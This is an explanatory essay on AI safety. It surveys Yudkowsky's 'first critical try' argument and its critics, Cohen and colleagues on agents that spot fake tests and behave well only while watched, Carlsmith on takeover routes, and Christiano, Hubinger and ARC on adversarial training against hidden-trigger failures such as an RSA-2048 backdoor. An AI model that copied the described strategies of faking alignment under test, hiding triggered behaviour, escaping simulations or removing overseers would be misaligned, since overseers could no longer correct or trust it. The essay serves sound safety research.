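Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made that argument in MIRI's 2022 *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons why he expects advanced AI to kill everyone. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work at least as well as people.) He wrote that alignment has to work on the "first critical try", the first time anyone runs a system so capable that it would kill everyone if it were unaligned. Such a system might be able to hack enough computers to build something smarter than itself, or to manipulate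 anyone it communicates with. Developers can gather as much information as they like from weaker systems before then, but a bad enough mistake with a system this capable would leave nobody to learn from it.

Yudkowsky would count a powerful AGI as a success if its chance of killing more than a billion people were below 50%. He thinks alignment is solvable in principle, and guesses that humanity would solve it within a century if every failure sent the world back four years to try again. In his view, most of the danger comes from having only one attempt. Time pressure adds to the danger, because he expects about five other developers to reach the same capability within two years of the leader.

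Developers cannot train a system by letting it produce lethal outputs and then marking them as bad, so they have to train it while it is too weak to do serious harm. The good behaviour it learns then must carry over to a far more capable system. This is distribution shift again, but the household robot trained in bungalows could be trained on stairs too, and developers have no such easy remedy here.

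Yudkowsky also expects some problems to appear only late. A system gains little by faking good behaviour until it is clever enough to fool its overseers. If such deception emerges about halfway through the sequence of problems that come with greater intelligence, the later half will first appear in systems that may already be hiding them. Developers could try to provoke the late problems early in the laboratory, but they would have to foresee each one, reproduce it in a weak system, and find a fix that still works in a strong one. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 20 such problems and developers have a 90% chance of handling each. If the problems are independent, the chance of handling all of them is 0.9^20, or about 12%. If one good fix takes care of many of them, the odds are much better.

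### Why safe experiments differ from the dangerous case

Yudkowsky restated the argument in May 2026 in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, partly out of frustration that other researchers kept misreading it. (ASI is artificial superintelligence, AI far more intelligent than any human.)

He starts from the claim that any theory of how to survive a superintelligence has to draw on experiments that don't kill everyone when they fail. In practice, this means experiments on AI that couldn't kill everyone if it tried, and that will know it couldn't if it reasons correctly. Better experimental design cannot remove this difference from the dangerous case, because the AI's inability to kill everyone is what makes the experiments safe. The first time anyone relies on the theory, it has to work for an AI that could kill everyone, even though it was tested only on AI that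 couldn't.

Yudkowsky compares this to deciding whom to trust with a billion dollars. Lending someone ten dollars and getting it back is weak evidence, because even a thief can see that ten dollars is not worth stealing. He also imagines a Greek city whose philosophers choose a future dictator by watching how a boy behaves. The boy knows they are watching, and bigger people punish him when he misbehaves, but neither will be true once he is dictator.

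The rule of three assumes that the trials resemble real use. If Yudkowsky is right, that assumption must be false for any system able to take over, and even a billion trials without a failure would put no upper bound on the system's failure rate once it has real power.

### Viking 1, Mars Observer and the Maginot Line

Yudkowsky illustrates the argument with two space probes and a line of forts. Each is an answer to a different reason for optimism.

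One such reason is that developers can repair a system after launch. NASA's engineers had planned for that with Viking 1, which worked on the surface of Mars for six years and could receive new software by radio. In November 1982 they sent an update to stop the ageing battery from running down too far. It accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the lander's antenna, so they couldn't send a correction, and they never regained contact. Yudkowsky doesn't conclude that repair channels are useless. He compares them to the wings of an aeroplane, which hold it up but don't remove its weight, so it falls if they break. If anything, AI developers face a harder problem than NASA did, because Viking's channel was lost by accident, while an AI that wanted to avoid correction would have every reason to attack the channel first.

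The loss of Mars Observer illustrates the problem of novelty. NASA launched the probe in September 1992, at a cost of $813 million, and lost contact 330 days later, three days before it was due to enter orbit. Investigators' best guess is that a valve leaked fuel and oxidiser vapours, which built up in the feed lines during eleven months of weightlessness and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had experience from earlier probes, vacuum chambers for testing, and essentially exact knowledge of the relevant physics, but no test on Earth reproduced eleven months of slow leakage in zero gravity. Yudkowsky argues that if this preparation was not enough for a fairly simple machine, developers who cannot explain how their own models work inside should expect much worse. He likens them to alchemists, who had many recipes that worked but little idea why.

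Yudkowsky's example of ruin, a failure bad enough to rule out another attempt, is the Maginot Line, which France began building in 1929. French commanders expected a German army to need at least three days, and more probably a week, to get through the Ardennes forest, leaving time to move up troops. Germany came through faster in 1940, and France fell. France fought many engagements and might have survived losing any one of them, but the war as a whole was a single attempt. Yudkowsky uses this example against people who reply that AI development will be gradual and will offer many chances to correct course. The German advance was also gradual, one battalion after another, but France could not rebuild its defences between battalions.

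Several readers objected to this history. One, citing the military historian Bret Devereaux, argued that the forts did their job of pushing the Germans into a single decisive battle elsewhere, and that France lost because its field army lost that battle. If so, the Maginot Line is a poor example of learning the wrong lesson from the previous war. It still works as an example of ruin, because one lost battle decided the outcome.

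### What the argument does not claim

Critics have often taken Yudkowsky to mean that nothing learned before the critical try is useful. Christiano, who expects experiments to teach a great deal, accused him of switching between that claim and the weaker one that the critical try has to succeed. Yudkowsky now explicitly rejects the stronger claim. He writes that Mars Observer came close to working because NASA had learned so much, and that it would have failed much earlier otherwise. He also denies that he wants anyone to derive a safe AI from pure mathematics, that every error with a superintelligence would be fatal, or that a takeover has to be instantaneous.

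One reader who defended the essay wrote that Yudkowsky had always asked whether developers can learn enough, not whether they can learn anything. The reader compared the critics to someone who is asked whether this month's painting sales will cover the rent and answers that selling paintings brings in money.

The critics' reading was somewhat understandable. Another reader went back to the 2022 list and found its remarks on what people can learn from weaker systems extremely negative, so Christiano's paraphrase was only a mild exaggeration. Yudkowsky does believe that these lessons will fall far short, but people can accept the point about retries without agreeing with him on that.

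### Tests that are dangerous or uninformative

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, published in *Science*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) make a related argument without the analogies. The co-authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook. They discuss long-term planning agents, which choose plans by how well they expect each one to serve a goal over a long period. They argue that an agent trained to maximise reward has a strong incentive to remove people who may one day withhold that reward from the process, if it gets the chance.

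Michael Cohen, the lead author, explained the reasoning in an interview with the Center for AI Policy. An agent that could seize control of its own reward could set it to the maximum, and its main concern would then be to stop anyone from interrupting. The chance of an interruption never reaches zero, so the agent always has a reason to spend more resources on reducing it. The argument depends on several assumptions, among them that the agent can understand the world at least as well as people do and that a takeover is possible.

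Testers could find out whether such an agent would take over by giving it a real opportunity, but it might succeed. A fake opportunity works as a test only if the agent is fooled. An agent that recognises the test can work out that it will reach the real world only by passing, and will behave well until then. Cohen expects that researchers could spend years publishing successful results with fake opportunities, none of which would apply to the first agent able to recognise them as fake. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) compares behaving well only during tests to Volkswagen's diesel cars, which detected emissions tests and switched to a cleaner mode during them.

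Suppose testers think an agent is equally likely to be safe or to take over given the chance, and that a dangerous agent recognises a fake opportunity 95% of the time and behaves safely when it does. If the agent passes one test, the estimated probability that it is dangerous falls from 50% to about 49%. If a dangerous agent has a separate 95% chance of recognising each test, passing a hundred tests lowers the estimate to about 0.6%. But if it recognises every test because it has learned what tests look like, the estimate stays at 50% after a hundred passes. So the argument is very strong if a dangerous agent always recognises tests, but weak if it sometimes fails to.

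Cohen and colleagues propose that governments ban developers from building sufficiently capable agents of this kind and strictly control the resources needed to build them. Cohen would relax the rules once someone can show how to make such agents safe. He thinks systems that only imitate people are much safer. He has also proposed an agent in a sealed room that cares only about reward received before the door opens, so it would gain nothing by influencing the outside world.

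### What makes a try critical

Joe Carlsmith thinks the phrase "first critical try" conflates several ideas. Someone who sips from a new bottle of water is making a critical try, because if the water is poisoned they won't get to learn from the mistake. People don't worry about this because the water is almost certainly safe. People also sometimes get hard things right the first time, as with the Moon landing, usually by practising in safer conditions that are similar enough to the real ones. He concludes that the real worry about AI is whether safer conditions can be similar enough, and that people can doubt this without arguing that failure would be final.

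Carlsmith ties the critical try to a decisive strategic advantage, a position from which AI systems could kill or disempower all humans if they tried. Human survival would then depend on what the systems choose to do, because nothing else would stop them. He distinguishes four ways AI systems could gain such an advantage.

| Type of advantage | What a takeover would require | How hard the situation is to avoid, in Carlsmith's view |
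|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One agent tries to take over alone | Avoidable if the rest of the world stays strong enough relative to each agent |
| Coordination | Several agents try, and work together | Harder, because people may need some AIs to keep others in check |
| Short-term correlation | Several agents seek power at about the same time, without working together | Harder still, because cutting communication between agents is not enough |
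| Long-term correlation | Several agents seek power over a longer period, without working together | Easier than the short-term case, because people have time to notice and respond |

Uncoordinated agents might still try to gain power at the same time if, for example, a war made it easier for all of them, or if one agent's visible attempt encouraged the rest. This is why Carlsmith thinks the third type may be hard to avoid indefinitely.

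On this analysis, developers have some control over whether there is a critical try. If power stays spread across many AIs and people, no single system may be in a position to take over. Yudkowsky replies that a scheme for having several superintelligences police one another must itself work the first time, because if it fails, everyone dies. He also expects sufficiently intelligent systems to strike a bargain among themselves that leaves humans out. His first reply correctly classifies the scheme as something people must get right on the first try, but the odds of success still depend on how good the scheme is.

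Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, suggests treating "first" as a matter of degree. A country's first rocket into orbit is a first try in a strong sense, while launching new astronauts in a capsule identical to ten that have already made the trip safely hardly counts as one. He thinks handing AI research over to powerful AI systems would be closer to the first rocket, because the systems will probably have new designs or training methods, they may recognise that they are no longer in a test, and exposure to new ideas may change their aims.

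He also expects more than one critical try, as each generation of AI helps to build the next. If each try has an independent one-in-three chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is 56% with two tries and 87% with five. Kokotajlo puts the chance of failure under current plans at 80% or 90%, partly because companies are racing one another. But he thinks people can make a try less like a first one by running very realistic tests and keeping the system from noticing them, and less critical by adding monitoring and backup protections.

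### How much carries over

Sam Marks, an alignment researcher whose earlier criticism was among those under discussion, agrees that there will be critical tries. He expects some probability of irrecoverable catastrophe at each level of capability, and thinks work on weaker AIs can reduce that probability substantially. This work includes alignment and control research, and getting weaker systems to do useful safety research. He and Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, think the dispute is about quantities, and neither thinks the 2026 essay gives a way to estimate them.

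This is the most serious weakness in the argument from analogy. Yudkowsky argues that the jump from weak AI to superintelligence must be much larger than the jump from NASA's test chambers to space, and he considers the opposite view too foolish to defend. He may well be right about the size of the jump, but that doesn't tell us how much less effective a given safety method would become, and three famous failures cannot show how often careful projects fail.

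A former aerospace engineer who commented on Yudkowsky's essay reported that about half of the earliest cubesats, small satellites built from standard parts, never made contact or failed within days. The failure rate later fell to around 20%, which the engineer attributed mostly to companies launching many copies of one design and using parts that had flown before. Experience carried over because the new satellites closely resembled the old ones. AI developers have no comparable failure rate for the step to superintelligence, though they can test how well safety methods transfer between weaker and stronger models.

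Steven Byrnes, another safety researcher, asks optimists to explain why an earlier step should make a later one safer. If physicists feared that a bomb of a certain size would ignite the atmosphere, testing one a tenth as large, then one a fifth as large, would not reassure them. Physicists did have this fear before the first atomic test in 1945, which Bostrom counts as the first man-made existential risk. They now know from their understanding of the underlying reactions that ignition was impossible. The example supports Yudkowsky where developers lack such an understanding, but it also shows that they don't need to run the dangerous experiment if they can acquire that understanding.

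### First attempts that succeed

Byrnes, who mostly shares Yudkowsky's pessimism, points out that having only one attempt doesn't by itself make a task hard. Both sides in a war get one attempt, and one of them usually wins. Germany's plan for 1940 was a single attempt, and it worked. Some single attempts are hopeless because practice differs greatly from the real attempt, or because the task itself is difficult.

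Yudkowsky answers that competent engineers decide whether to attempt a task by how well they understand it. An aerospace engineer will try to land a probe on Mars because established science strongly implies that the design will work if nothing unexpected happens, and years of careful preparation deal with the unexpected. The same engineer would refuse to build a contagious virus that reverses ageing, because no theory explains what a working one would look like, and extra caution cannot make up for that. Yudkowsky thinks superintelligence is much more like the virus. This is a better argument than pointing to the failed probes, because it explains why some first attempts succeed. It could turn out to be wrong if researchers learn to read what is happening inside AI systems, and Kokotajlo places much of his remaining hope in that research.

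Some readers asked whether an AI attempting a takeover would also have only one attempt, with no rehearsal. One defender replied that a vastly more intelligent AI wouldn't need one, just as an adult doesn't need practice to beat a baby at chess. That fits a true superintelligence better than the first AI to make an attempt, which might misjudge how people would react. An AI might also survive a failed attempt by hiding copies of itself and try again, but people would not get a second chance after a successful takeover.

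Greenblatt believes most of the hope lies in handing safety research over to AIs that will do it well, while avoiding a takeover before then. He notes that the handover could itself count as the first critical try. Another reader complained that the essay doesn't deal with plans of this kind. In a partial reply in the comments, Yudkowsky doubted that a datacentre full of AI "geniuses" would be wise enough to align its successors, but said he would count it as a victory if such systems could keep the world stable and recognise when they were unable to align the next generation. In several war games run by Kokotajlo's group, mildly superhuman AIs did recognise this and told the heads of their companies that they could not reliably align the next models and needed to slow down, but the executives, worried about competitors, overruled them.

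## The view that failures can be searched for before deployment

Yudkowsky argues that developers cannot learn from a real takeover, but they can test a system in invented situations and train on the results before it controls anything. Christiano developed this idea in a 2016 essay, *Learning with catastrophes*, which treats worst-case training as a learning problem with its own rules. He wanted to show that a learner could avoid catastrophes under much weaker statistical assumptions than machine learning usually needs.

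### A detector that can judge invented situations

In Christiano's model, an agent works through a series of episodes. Each episode produces a reward between 0 and 1 and a transcript, the full record of what the agent observed and did. During training, developers can show any transcript, real or made up, to a catastrophe detector, such as a quality analyst who decides whether it looks catastrophic. Made-up transcripts let developers start training before the agent's first real episode. The agent cannot consult the detector during a real episode, because nobody has time to review each action.

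Two numbers measure how well a learning method does: the probability that it ever causes a real catastrophe, and the total reward it earns if it doesn't. Under the model's assumptions, at least one policy never produces a catastrophic transcript, however the environment behaves. The learner has to do about as well as the best such policy, but need not match a reckless policy that earns more.

Christiano wants the detector to flag a transcript only if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision based on observations plausible enough that people could expect it to cope with them. Suppose a hospital pharmacy machine reads prescriptions and patient records, and can dispense a drug, ask a pharmacist or refuse. If it gives an adult dose to a patient whose record shows a weight of 4 kg, it has made a catastrophically bad decision. If someone has entered a complete and consistent adult record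 for the baby, the outcome is just as bad, but the machine's observations contained no sign of the error.

People also have to decide how bad an outcome must be to count as a catastrophe. Christiano's example is a self-driving car that speeds up to 65 mph in a residential area and hits a pedestrian. The Alignment Research Center would call a car hitting a pedestrian undesirable but not catastrophic, and its example of a catastrophe is the destruction of all life on Earth. A broader definition protects more people but makes it less likely that any useful policy can avoid every catastrophe.

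### Searching every environment

If calls to the detector cost nothing, the problem has a simple solution. Before each real episode, developers would do the following:

1. Run the agent in every possible environment and collect the transcripts.
2. If any transcript is catastrophic, add it to the agent's training data with a reward of −1 and go back to step 1.

If a full search finds no catastrophe, the agent is safe to use for the next episode, because the real world is one of the environments it has already faced.

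Christiano notes that the loop must end if the agent is a competent learner. The number of failures is at most the time the agent needs to learn the best catastrophe-free policy, plus the number of real episodes. Each failure puts the agent at least one point behind the safe policy, which never scores below 0, while a real episode can put it at most one point ahead. For example, if the agent's total score ends up no more than 200 points behind the safe policy's, the search can find at most 1,200 failures over 1,000 real episodes, however many environments exist.

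The penalty of −1 is only one point below the worst ordinary reward, and it can be that small because the search adds the failure to the data as often as the agent needs to see it.

The difficulty is the number of possible inputs to search. If the pharmacy machine could receive any of 10 observations at each of 20 steps, there would be 10^20 possible sequences, and checking a billion of them per second would take about 3,200 years. Each additional step would multiply that time by ten. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10^94 possible 20-token prompts.

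### Replacing the search with an opponent

Christiano's practical version replaces the exhaustive search with a second learner, the adversary, which plays the part of the environment. The two take turns, with the agent choosing actions and the adversary choosing observations, until they have produced a transcript. If the detector flags the transcript, the agent trains on it with a reward of −1, the adversary trains on it with +1, and the count of safe games resets to zero. If the transcript is safe, the adversary gets −1 and the count goes up by one. After N safe games in a row, the agent goes on to a real episode, and the games start again before the next one.

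In an example with the pharmacy machine and N = 3, the adversary first writes an ordinary 5 mg prescription for a healthy adult, and the machine dispenses it. Next it writes one for 500 mg, and the machine asks a pharmacist. In the third game it writes a 5 mg prescription for a patient who weighs 4 kg. The machine has learned to check the dose but not the patient, so it dispenses the drug. The detector flags the transcript, the count returns to zero, and both players train on the result.

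The machine starts checking weights. The adversary has had some success with patient records, so it tries one that lists a three-week-old baby's weight as 40 kg. The machine fails again and learns to compare weight with age. The adversary then tries a record with no weight, a baby with kidney disease and two records that contradict each other. The machine asks a pharmacist each time, and after those three safe games it serves a real patient.

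The adversary in these games never wrote two prescriptions from different doctors that were each harmless alone and lethal together. A larger N would not necessarily help, because the agent can get through any number of games while still having a kind of failure that the adversary never proposes. Christiano hoped the adversary would be good enough that if it couldn't produce a catastrophe, the real world couldn't either. He also thought the method had serious problems and would not work without other techniques. In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022), Redwood Research later used adversarial training on a language model to try to keep it from producing text about injuries.

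### What a good guess is worth

Ryan Carey's *Online Learning 2* (October 2016), which develops an idea of Jessica Taylor's, gives one answer to the question of how good the adversary has to be. It uses a bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options and sees the result. Each option is an "expert", a complete rule for responding to inputs. The learner can try dangerous experts freely at first, because the trials take place in simulation or human overseers only evaluate the choices. It must then pick one expert to deploy.

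An expert's score on an input is R − C/τ, where R is its reward (at most b), C is its risk of catastrophe, and τ is the risk tolerance. Because τ is tiny, a certain catastrophe lowers the score by a very large amount, 1/τ. A learner that tests K experts on ordinary inputs needs a number of trials proportional to K(b + 1/τ)² ln(1/δ)/ε² to come within ε of the best one with probability 1 − δ. The 1/τ term makes this number impractically large, as it is for plain testing.

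Now suppose the learner has a guess, for each expert, about which inputs are dangerous, and no input's true share of the expert's risk is more than a times the weight the guess gives it. The learner draws test inputs from the guess and scales down the penalties to correct for testing dangerous inputs more often. It also caps each penalty at a(ε + b). The cap does no harm as long as one expert is perfectly safe, because any expert dangerous enough for the cap to distort its average still scores so far below the safe one that the learner rejects it. The number of trials now grows with K(b + a(ε + b))² ln(1/δ)/ε² and no longer depends on τ.

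Ignoring constant factors, with ten experts, b = 1, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and a risk tolerance of one in a million, the first formula gives about 3 quadrillion trials. The second gives about 37 million if a is 100. A commenter on the post thought that simply testing each expert repeatedly would lead to a similar conclusion. The reply was that the number of trials such testing needs on ordinary inputs depends on 1/τ, and that the main idea was to make it depend on a instead.

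The value of *a* measures the adversary's skill. If the guess gives no weight to a pair of prescriptions that is lethal in combination, *a* is infinite and the guarantee no longer holds. Carey admits that finding a guess with a grain of truth for every expert may be very difficult. The learner also has to know how often each input will come up in deployment.

A follow-up, *Online Learning 3*, drops that last requirement and the separate training phase. An opponent now chooses the rewards and risks at every step. The learner either makes a check, which shows it the result but earns nothing, or acts and earns a payoff it does not see. Over T steps, both the regret and the number of checks grow in proportion to T^(5/6), with no dependence on τ. That is about 10% of a million steps, or 1% of a trillion, again ignoring constants. This improves on the low-stakes bound, which became useless once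 a single decision could destroy everything. But the learner must start with overestimates of how often it should check each option, which cannot be too exaggerated in total, and it must have an option that is always safe. Many AI systems can stay safe by doing nothing, but the post gives self-driving cars and spy drones as exceptions.

### Verification and interpretability

By 2018 Christiano had listed adversarial training, verification and interpretability as approaches to improving worst-case performance. He considered the difficulty of this one of the most likely reasons why aligning AI built with existing methods might be impossible. He distinguished benign failures, in which a system performs badly when it meets something unfamiliar, from malign failures, in which it stays competent but works towards a goal nobody intended. He thought eliminating benign failures in the worst case was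 neither necessary nor possible, but had more hope of eliminating malign ones.

Verification means proving mathematically that no input makes the system behave badly. A proof would cover the lethal pair of prescriptions even if nobody had thought of that combination. But verification needs a network that a proof method can handle and a precise statement of the property to prove. For an image classifier, the statement might be that changing each pixel by a tiny amount never changes the label. Nobody knows how to write a formula for "this plan does no irreparable harm". A proof about the wrong formula could be worse than no proof, because people would trust it.

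Christiano thought the proofs might be manageable, because developers can train a network to be easy to analyse and may need to prove only a weak property. Specification seemed to him more likely to be a fatal obstacle, and he offered three partial answers. Developers could train a slow, careful model of the human overseer and prove that the fast system always satisfies it, though the proof would not catch mistakes in the slow model. They could build a trusted overseer in stages, using verified systems from one stage to build the next, though they would still have to verify the first stage. Or they could do without a formal specification and give the adversary a wider set of attacks than real inputs allow, with a checker that can judge those too. If this adversary finds nothing, the real inputs are also covered, and the wider set can be easier to reason about than a huge number of individual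 inputs.

A critic objected that proof methods assume unlimited, fast access to the specification, while human judgement is slow and expensive. Christiano replied that if the safety property is easy to satisfy and the system's main task is hard, verification might not add much to the cost of training. The critic agreed that cost was not a clear obstacle.

Interpretability research tries to work out what a network is computing internally. The AI company Anthropic suggests that this could speed up searches for bad behaviour, and wants to know whether a model reaches a harmless answer for the right reasons. Christiano hoped interpretability would expose malign failures because training makes a part of a network intelligent only if that part does something during training. A competent betrayal would therefore have to use parts of the network that already run on ordinary training data, where developers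 can look for them.

The people or AI systems searching for failures must understand a model that may be smarter than they are. Fixing the failures they find creates another danger, because many rounds of training might remove only the ones they can understand. Christiano advised developers who are at all unsure of their methods to treat the discovery of a potentially catastrophic failure as a near miss and seriously rework the project.

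### Objections to the search

All of these methods need a human or AI judge to recognise a catastrophe, and a system more capable than its judge might propose one that looks harmless. Christiano would use a human judge only for weak systems. For stronger ones he wants a team of humans and AI that is more competent than the system in training and can find out what that system knows about its own actions. The Alignment Research Center starts with a weaker but trusted AI, gives it more time to think, and lets it question the stronger system, check the answers for inconsistencies, run its own experiments and flag anything it doesn't understand.

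Such a detector needs only a small chance of recognising each harmful plan for a deceptive system to look different from a benign one, at least to someone who can estimate very small probabilities. But if the deceptive system can identify plans that the detector has no chance of recognising, the two systems will look the same. False alarms cause a similar problem. Small alterations to an image can make a classifier mislabel it, and some harmless actions might likewise trigger the detector more often than a deceptive system makes a mistake. The search therefore depends on overseeing systems smarter than the overseer, which is the hardest part of the low-stakes problem.

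Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised a different problem in the comments on *Learning with catastrophes*. If the environment can do anything and the detector judges only outcomes, no policy is safe, because some environment will produce a catastrophe whatever the agent does. A reader replied that Christiano's detector also sees actions and flags only bad decisions. Shah knew this but thought it changed the goal, because a detector that judges decisions can flag only catastrophes the agent could have foreseen. The method therefore does not promise that no catastrophe will ever happen. The reader eventually agreed that the essay should have said so, but added that an agent responsible for preventing every catastrophe would spend much of its effort guarding against them and neglect its job. Accepting the weaker goal seems reasonable, though it means that accidents nobody could have foreseen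 remain possible even if the search finds no failures.

Failures in simulation are harmless only if the system stays in the simulation. Carey acknowledged that if an AI could escape during training, developers could no longer allow it to fail there. A mistake in a simulated pharmacy can't poison anyone, but a system able to break into the computer running the simulation could cause real harm during any test, which makes testing it as dangerous as deploying it.

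A system might also stay inside the simulation but recognise it as one, as Cohen and colleagues fear. An exhaustive search would address this because it includes situations identical to real ones, and a system can't behave differently in two situations that look exactly the same to it. But an actual adversary produces only some situations, and these may share a flaw that gives them away. The search's usefulness against a deceptive system therefore depends largely on how realistic the adversary can make its situations.

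Finally, the adversary has to find every kind of failure, because any one it misses could occur after deployment. Christiano illustrated the difficulty by supposing that the Nth failure takes 2^N seconds to find. A year of searching would then find 24 failures, and a thousand times more computing power would add only about ten. The world is far larger than any training process, so other failures would continue to appear there.

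His response was to make the adversary's job easier. Interpretability could help it find weak spots, AI assistants could make it more capable, and developers could simplify the system's inputs so that they are easier to fake. The adversary might even alter the system's internal computation directly, within limits, because with complete freedom it could make any system fail. A critic thought that an adversary with enough help might plausibly find every failure, but that confirming this would be very hard. Some failures may depend on inputs that no adversary can construct, and *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* explores using pseudo-inputs in their place.

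## The proposal to train against failures that nobody can construct

The adversary in Christiano's games has to write out the exact situation in which a system fails, but for some failures no adversary can do this. Suppose the pharmacy machine behaves well unless a record contains the two prime factors of RSA-2048, in which case it dispenses a lethal dose. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number from a public factoring challenge, and nobody has factored it. The machine can check a proposed pair of factors with one multiplication, but the adversary would have to find them. The games would not expose the failure however long they ran, and the machine could start dispensing lethal doses once somebody published the factors.

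Christiano devised the RSA example. Evan Hubinger, then doing research at the AI company OpenAI, generalised it in his 2019 essay *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*. A deceptively aligned system can make its bad behaviour depend on any condition that is easier to recognise than to produce. Hubinger also gave the example of an input containing a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics at the time. Nobody knew in 2019 whether a proof existed, so an adversary could not have shown that such an input was possible.

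In a 2025 talk, *Low probability estimation*, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) described a simpler condition that doesn't involve mathematics. In his example, a model works out the current year from the news articles it reads, behaves normally until 2032, and then does something completely different. Testers could change the dates on old articles, but a capable model may notice that other details don't fit and conclude that it is being tested.

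### Describing a situation instead of constructing it

Christiano proposed letting the adversary describe an input that might make the machine fail, without having to construct it. Such a description, called a pseudo-input, could be "a patient record that contains the factors of RSA-2048". A judge then works out how the machine would behave if it received such a record, and training penalises the machine if that behaviour would be bad.

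He required that it be easy enough for an agent to never behave unacceptably on any pseudo-input, and easy for the adversary to find a bad pseudo-input if one exists. These requirements are in tension, because allowing more kinds of description makes failures easier to find but also admits some descriptions on which any system would fail. For example, "an input that contains X" is a fair pseudo-input, but "inputs that would cause the agent to want to kill everyone" is not, because the failure is part of the description.

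Christiano wants the standard that separates acceptable from "unacceptable" behavior to meet two conditions. People should be happy with a system that always meets the standard and also earns a high average reward, and meeting the standard should not make a hard task much harder. An honest mistake is acceptable, and so is doing nothing interesting. The pharmacy machine can refuse every difficult prescription without breaking the standard, although its average reward would fall.

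### Weighing each description by its probability

Hubinger turned this proposal into a formula. Let M be the model, x a situation it might meet, and α a pseudo-input, treated as a test that each situation passes or fails. C(M, x) is true if M behaves unacceptably in situation x. Amp(M) is an amplified version of the model, for example a person who can put many questions to M before answering. In the simplest version, Amp(M) names a pseudo-input on which M is particularly likely to behave unacceptably, which Hubinger writes as Adv(M), and decides whether M really would behave unacceptably there. If so, M receives a penalty of 1.

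That version treats a bizarre situation as seriously as a common one, so Hubinger weights each description by how likely it is to come up:

P(C(M, x) | x ~ deploy) ≈ max over α of P(α(x) | x ~ deploy) × P(C(M, x) | α(x), x ~ deploy)

Here "x ~ deploy" means that x is drawn from the situations the model will meet in deployment. The left side is the probability that the model behaves unacceptably in such a situation. On the right side, the adversary searches for the description that maximizes the probability that a situation fits it, multiplied by the probability of unacceptable behaviour if one does. Amp(M) estimates both probabilities, and their product becomes the penalty.

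Suppose the adversary has two descriptions of patient records for the pharmacy machine, with invented probabilities.

| Description | Chance that a record fits it | Chance of a lethal dose if it does | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two doctors have prescribed drugs for the same patient | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 billion |
| The record contains the factors of RSA-2048 | 1 in 100 million | 90% | 9 in 1 billion |

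The adversary picks the factors, and the penalty is their product, nine in a billion. Over a billion records, the machine would give about nine lethal doses for that reason. If training cuts the 90% to one in 10,000, the product falls to one in a trillion. The case of the two doctors is then the worst one remaining, and the adversary picks it next. The largest product cannot exceed the true probability of failure, because it counts only failures that fit one description. It can be far lower if the failures are scattered over many unrelated kinds of situation.

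The weighting also reduces the need to ban unfair descriptions. If the adversary describes a record only as one that would make the machine poison the patient, any machine given such a record will do so, but for a good machine the chance of such a record arising is close to zero. Hubinger points out that the adversary could propose "an input on which M is unacceptable". Someone would then have to estimate how often such inputs arise, which is the original problem, so a description is useful only if it gives the judge some information.

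### Why the penalty depends on seeing inside the model

Nobody can run the pharmacy machine on a record that contains the factors, so a judge cannot learn the 90% in the table from the machine's past behaviour. With no other evidence, the judge might put the figure at 1% for every machine. A harmless machine and a lethal one would then receive the same penalty, and training would not favour either. To tell them apart, the judge has to find the part of the network that checks for the factors and see what it controls.

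Hubinger's scheme depends on several conditions. When the judge estimates that the risk is low, it must really be low. Every dangerous model must have some description that convinces the judge of the danger, and the adversary must be able to find that description without too much trouble. Training must also be able to find a safe model that the judge can recognise as safe. A suspicious judge makes every condition except the last easier to meet. If it distrusts whatever it cannot understand, it will seldom approve a dangerous model, but it will approve a harmless one only if that model is very transparent, and making a model transparent may make it less capable. Hubinger considers the last condition the most critical. If no method can make a capable model transparent enough, he sees little chance that the scheme will work.

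The judge is built from the model it judges, so if M is deceptive, Amp(M) may be too. Hubinger would build the judge from an older version of the model that developers already trust. Suppose a model needs at least 1,000 training steps before it can deceive a judge built from its earlier self. Developers could check the model shortly before that point. If it failed, they could find the first bad version by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about ten checks, and restart training from just before that version. This works only if somebody knows how many steps are safe.

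### Estimating the probability without an example

In 2024, the Alignment Research Center described its own version in *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*. It expects its methods to supply the relaxation that Hubinger's scheme needs. The adversary proposes a probability distribution over inputs, and an algorithm estimates how often the model would cause a catastrophe on inputs from that distribution, even if nobody finds an input that causes one. The adversary adjusts the distribution to raise the estimate, and training adjusts the model to lower it.

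For the model that waits for 2032, Hilton would have testers write news articles and randomly fill in the names and other details they are unsure of. They would not know which version was convincing, but with enough randomisation, one of the possible versions might be. The algorithm might then detect three neurons that each check a different detail, and find that the model would misbehave if all three fired at once. It could report a risk without determining what would make any of them fire.

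The probabilities in such a calculation can be tiny. ARC imagines a catastrophe detector that flags an action only if the detector's internal representation of it is too large in 20 directions at once. Suppose an analyst finds the feature in the model responsible for each direction, and each feature is active one time in a hundred. If the features are independent, the probability that all 20 are active together is (1/100)^20, or 10^−40. Sampling would never find such a case, but the analyst can estimate its probability with only enough data to see each feature separately.

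Even a rough estimate can be useful. ARC argues that a harmless system will almost never cause a catastrophe by accident, because catastrophes are complicated, whereas a deceptive system will sometimes mistake a test for a real opportunity and act on it. The deceptive system's rate of catastrophic behavior may be tiny and still be far higher than the harmless system's.

To calculate such a rate, ARC joins the model and the detector into one large network that outputs 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise. It then passes an approximate description of the whole distribution through the network, one layer at a time. The simplest method describes the activations, the numbers a layer's neurons produce, by a Gaussian distribution, which is the bell curve extended to many dimensions. At each layer, the algorithm computes the mean of every activation and how the activations vary together, then passes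 on the Gaussian with those values. At the last layer, it reads off the probability of a 1.

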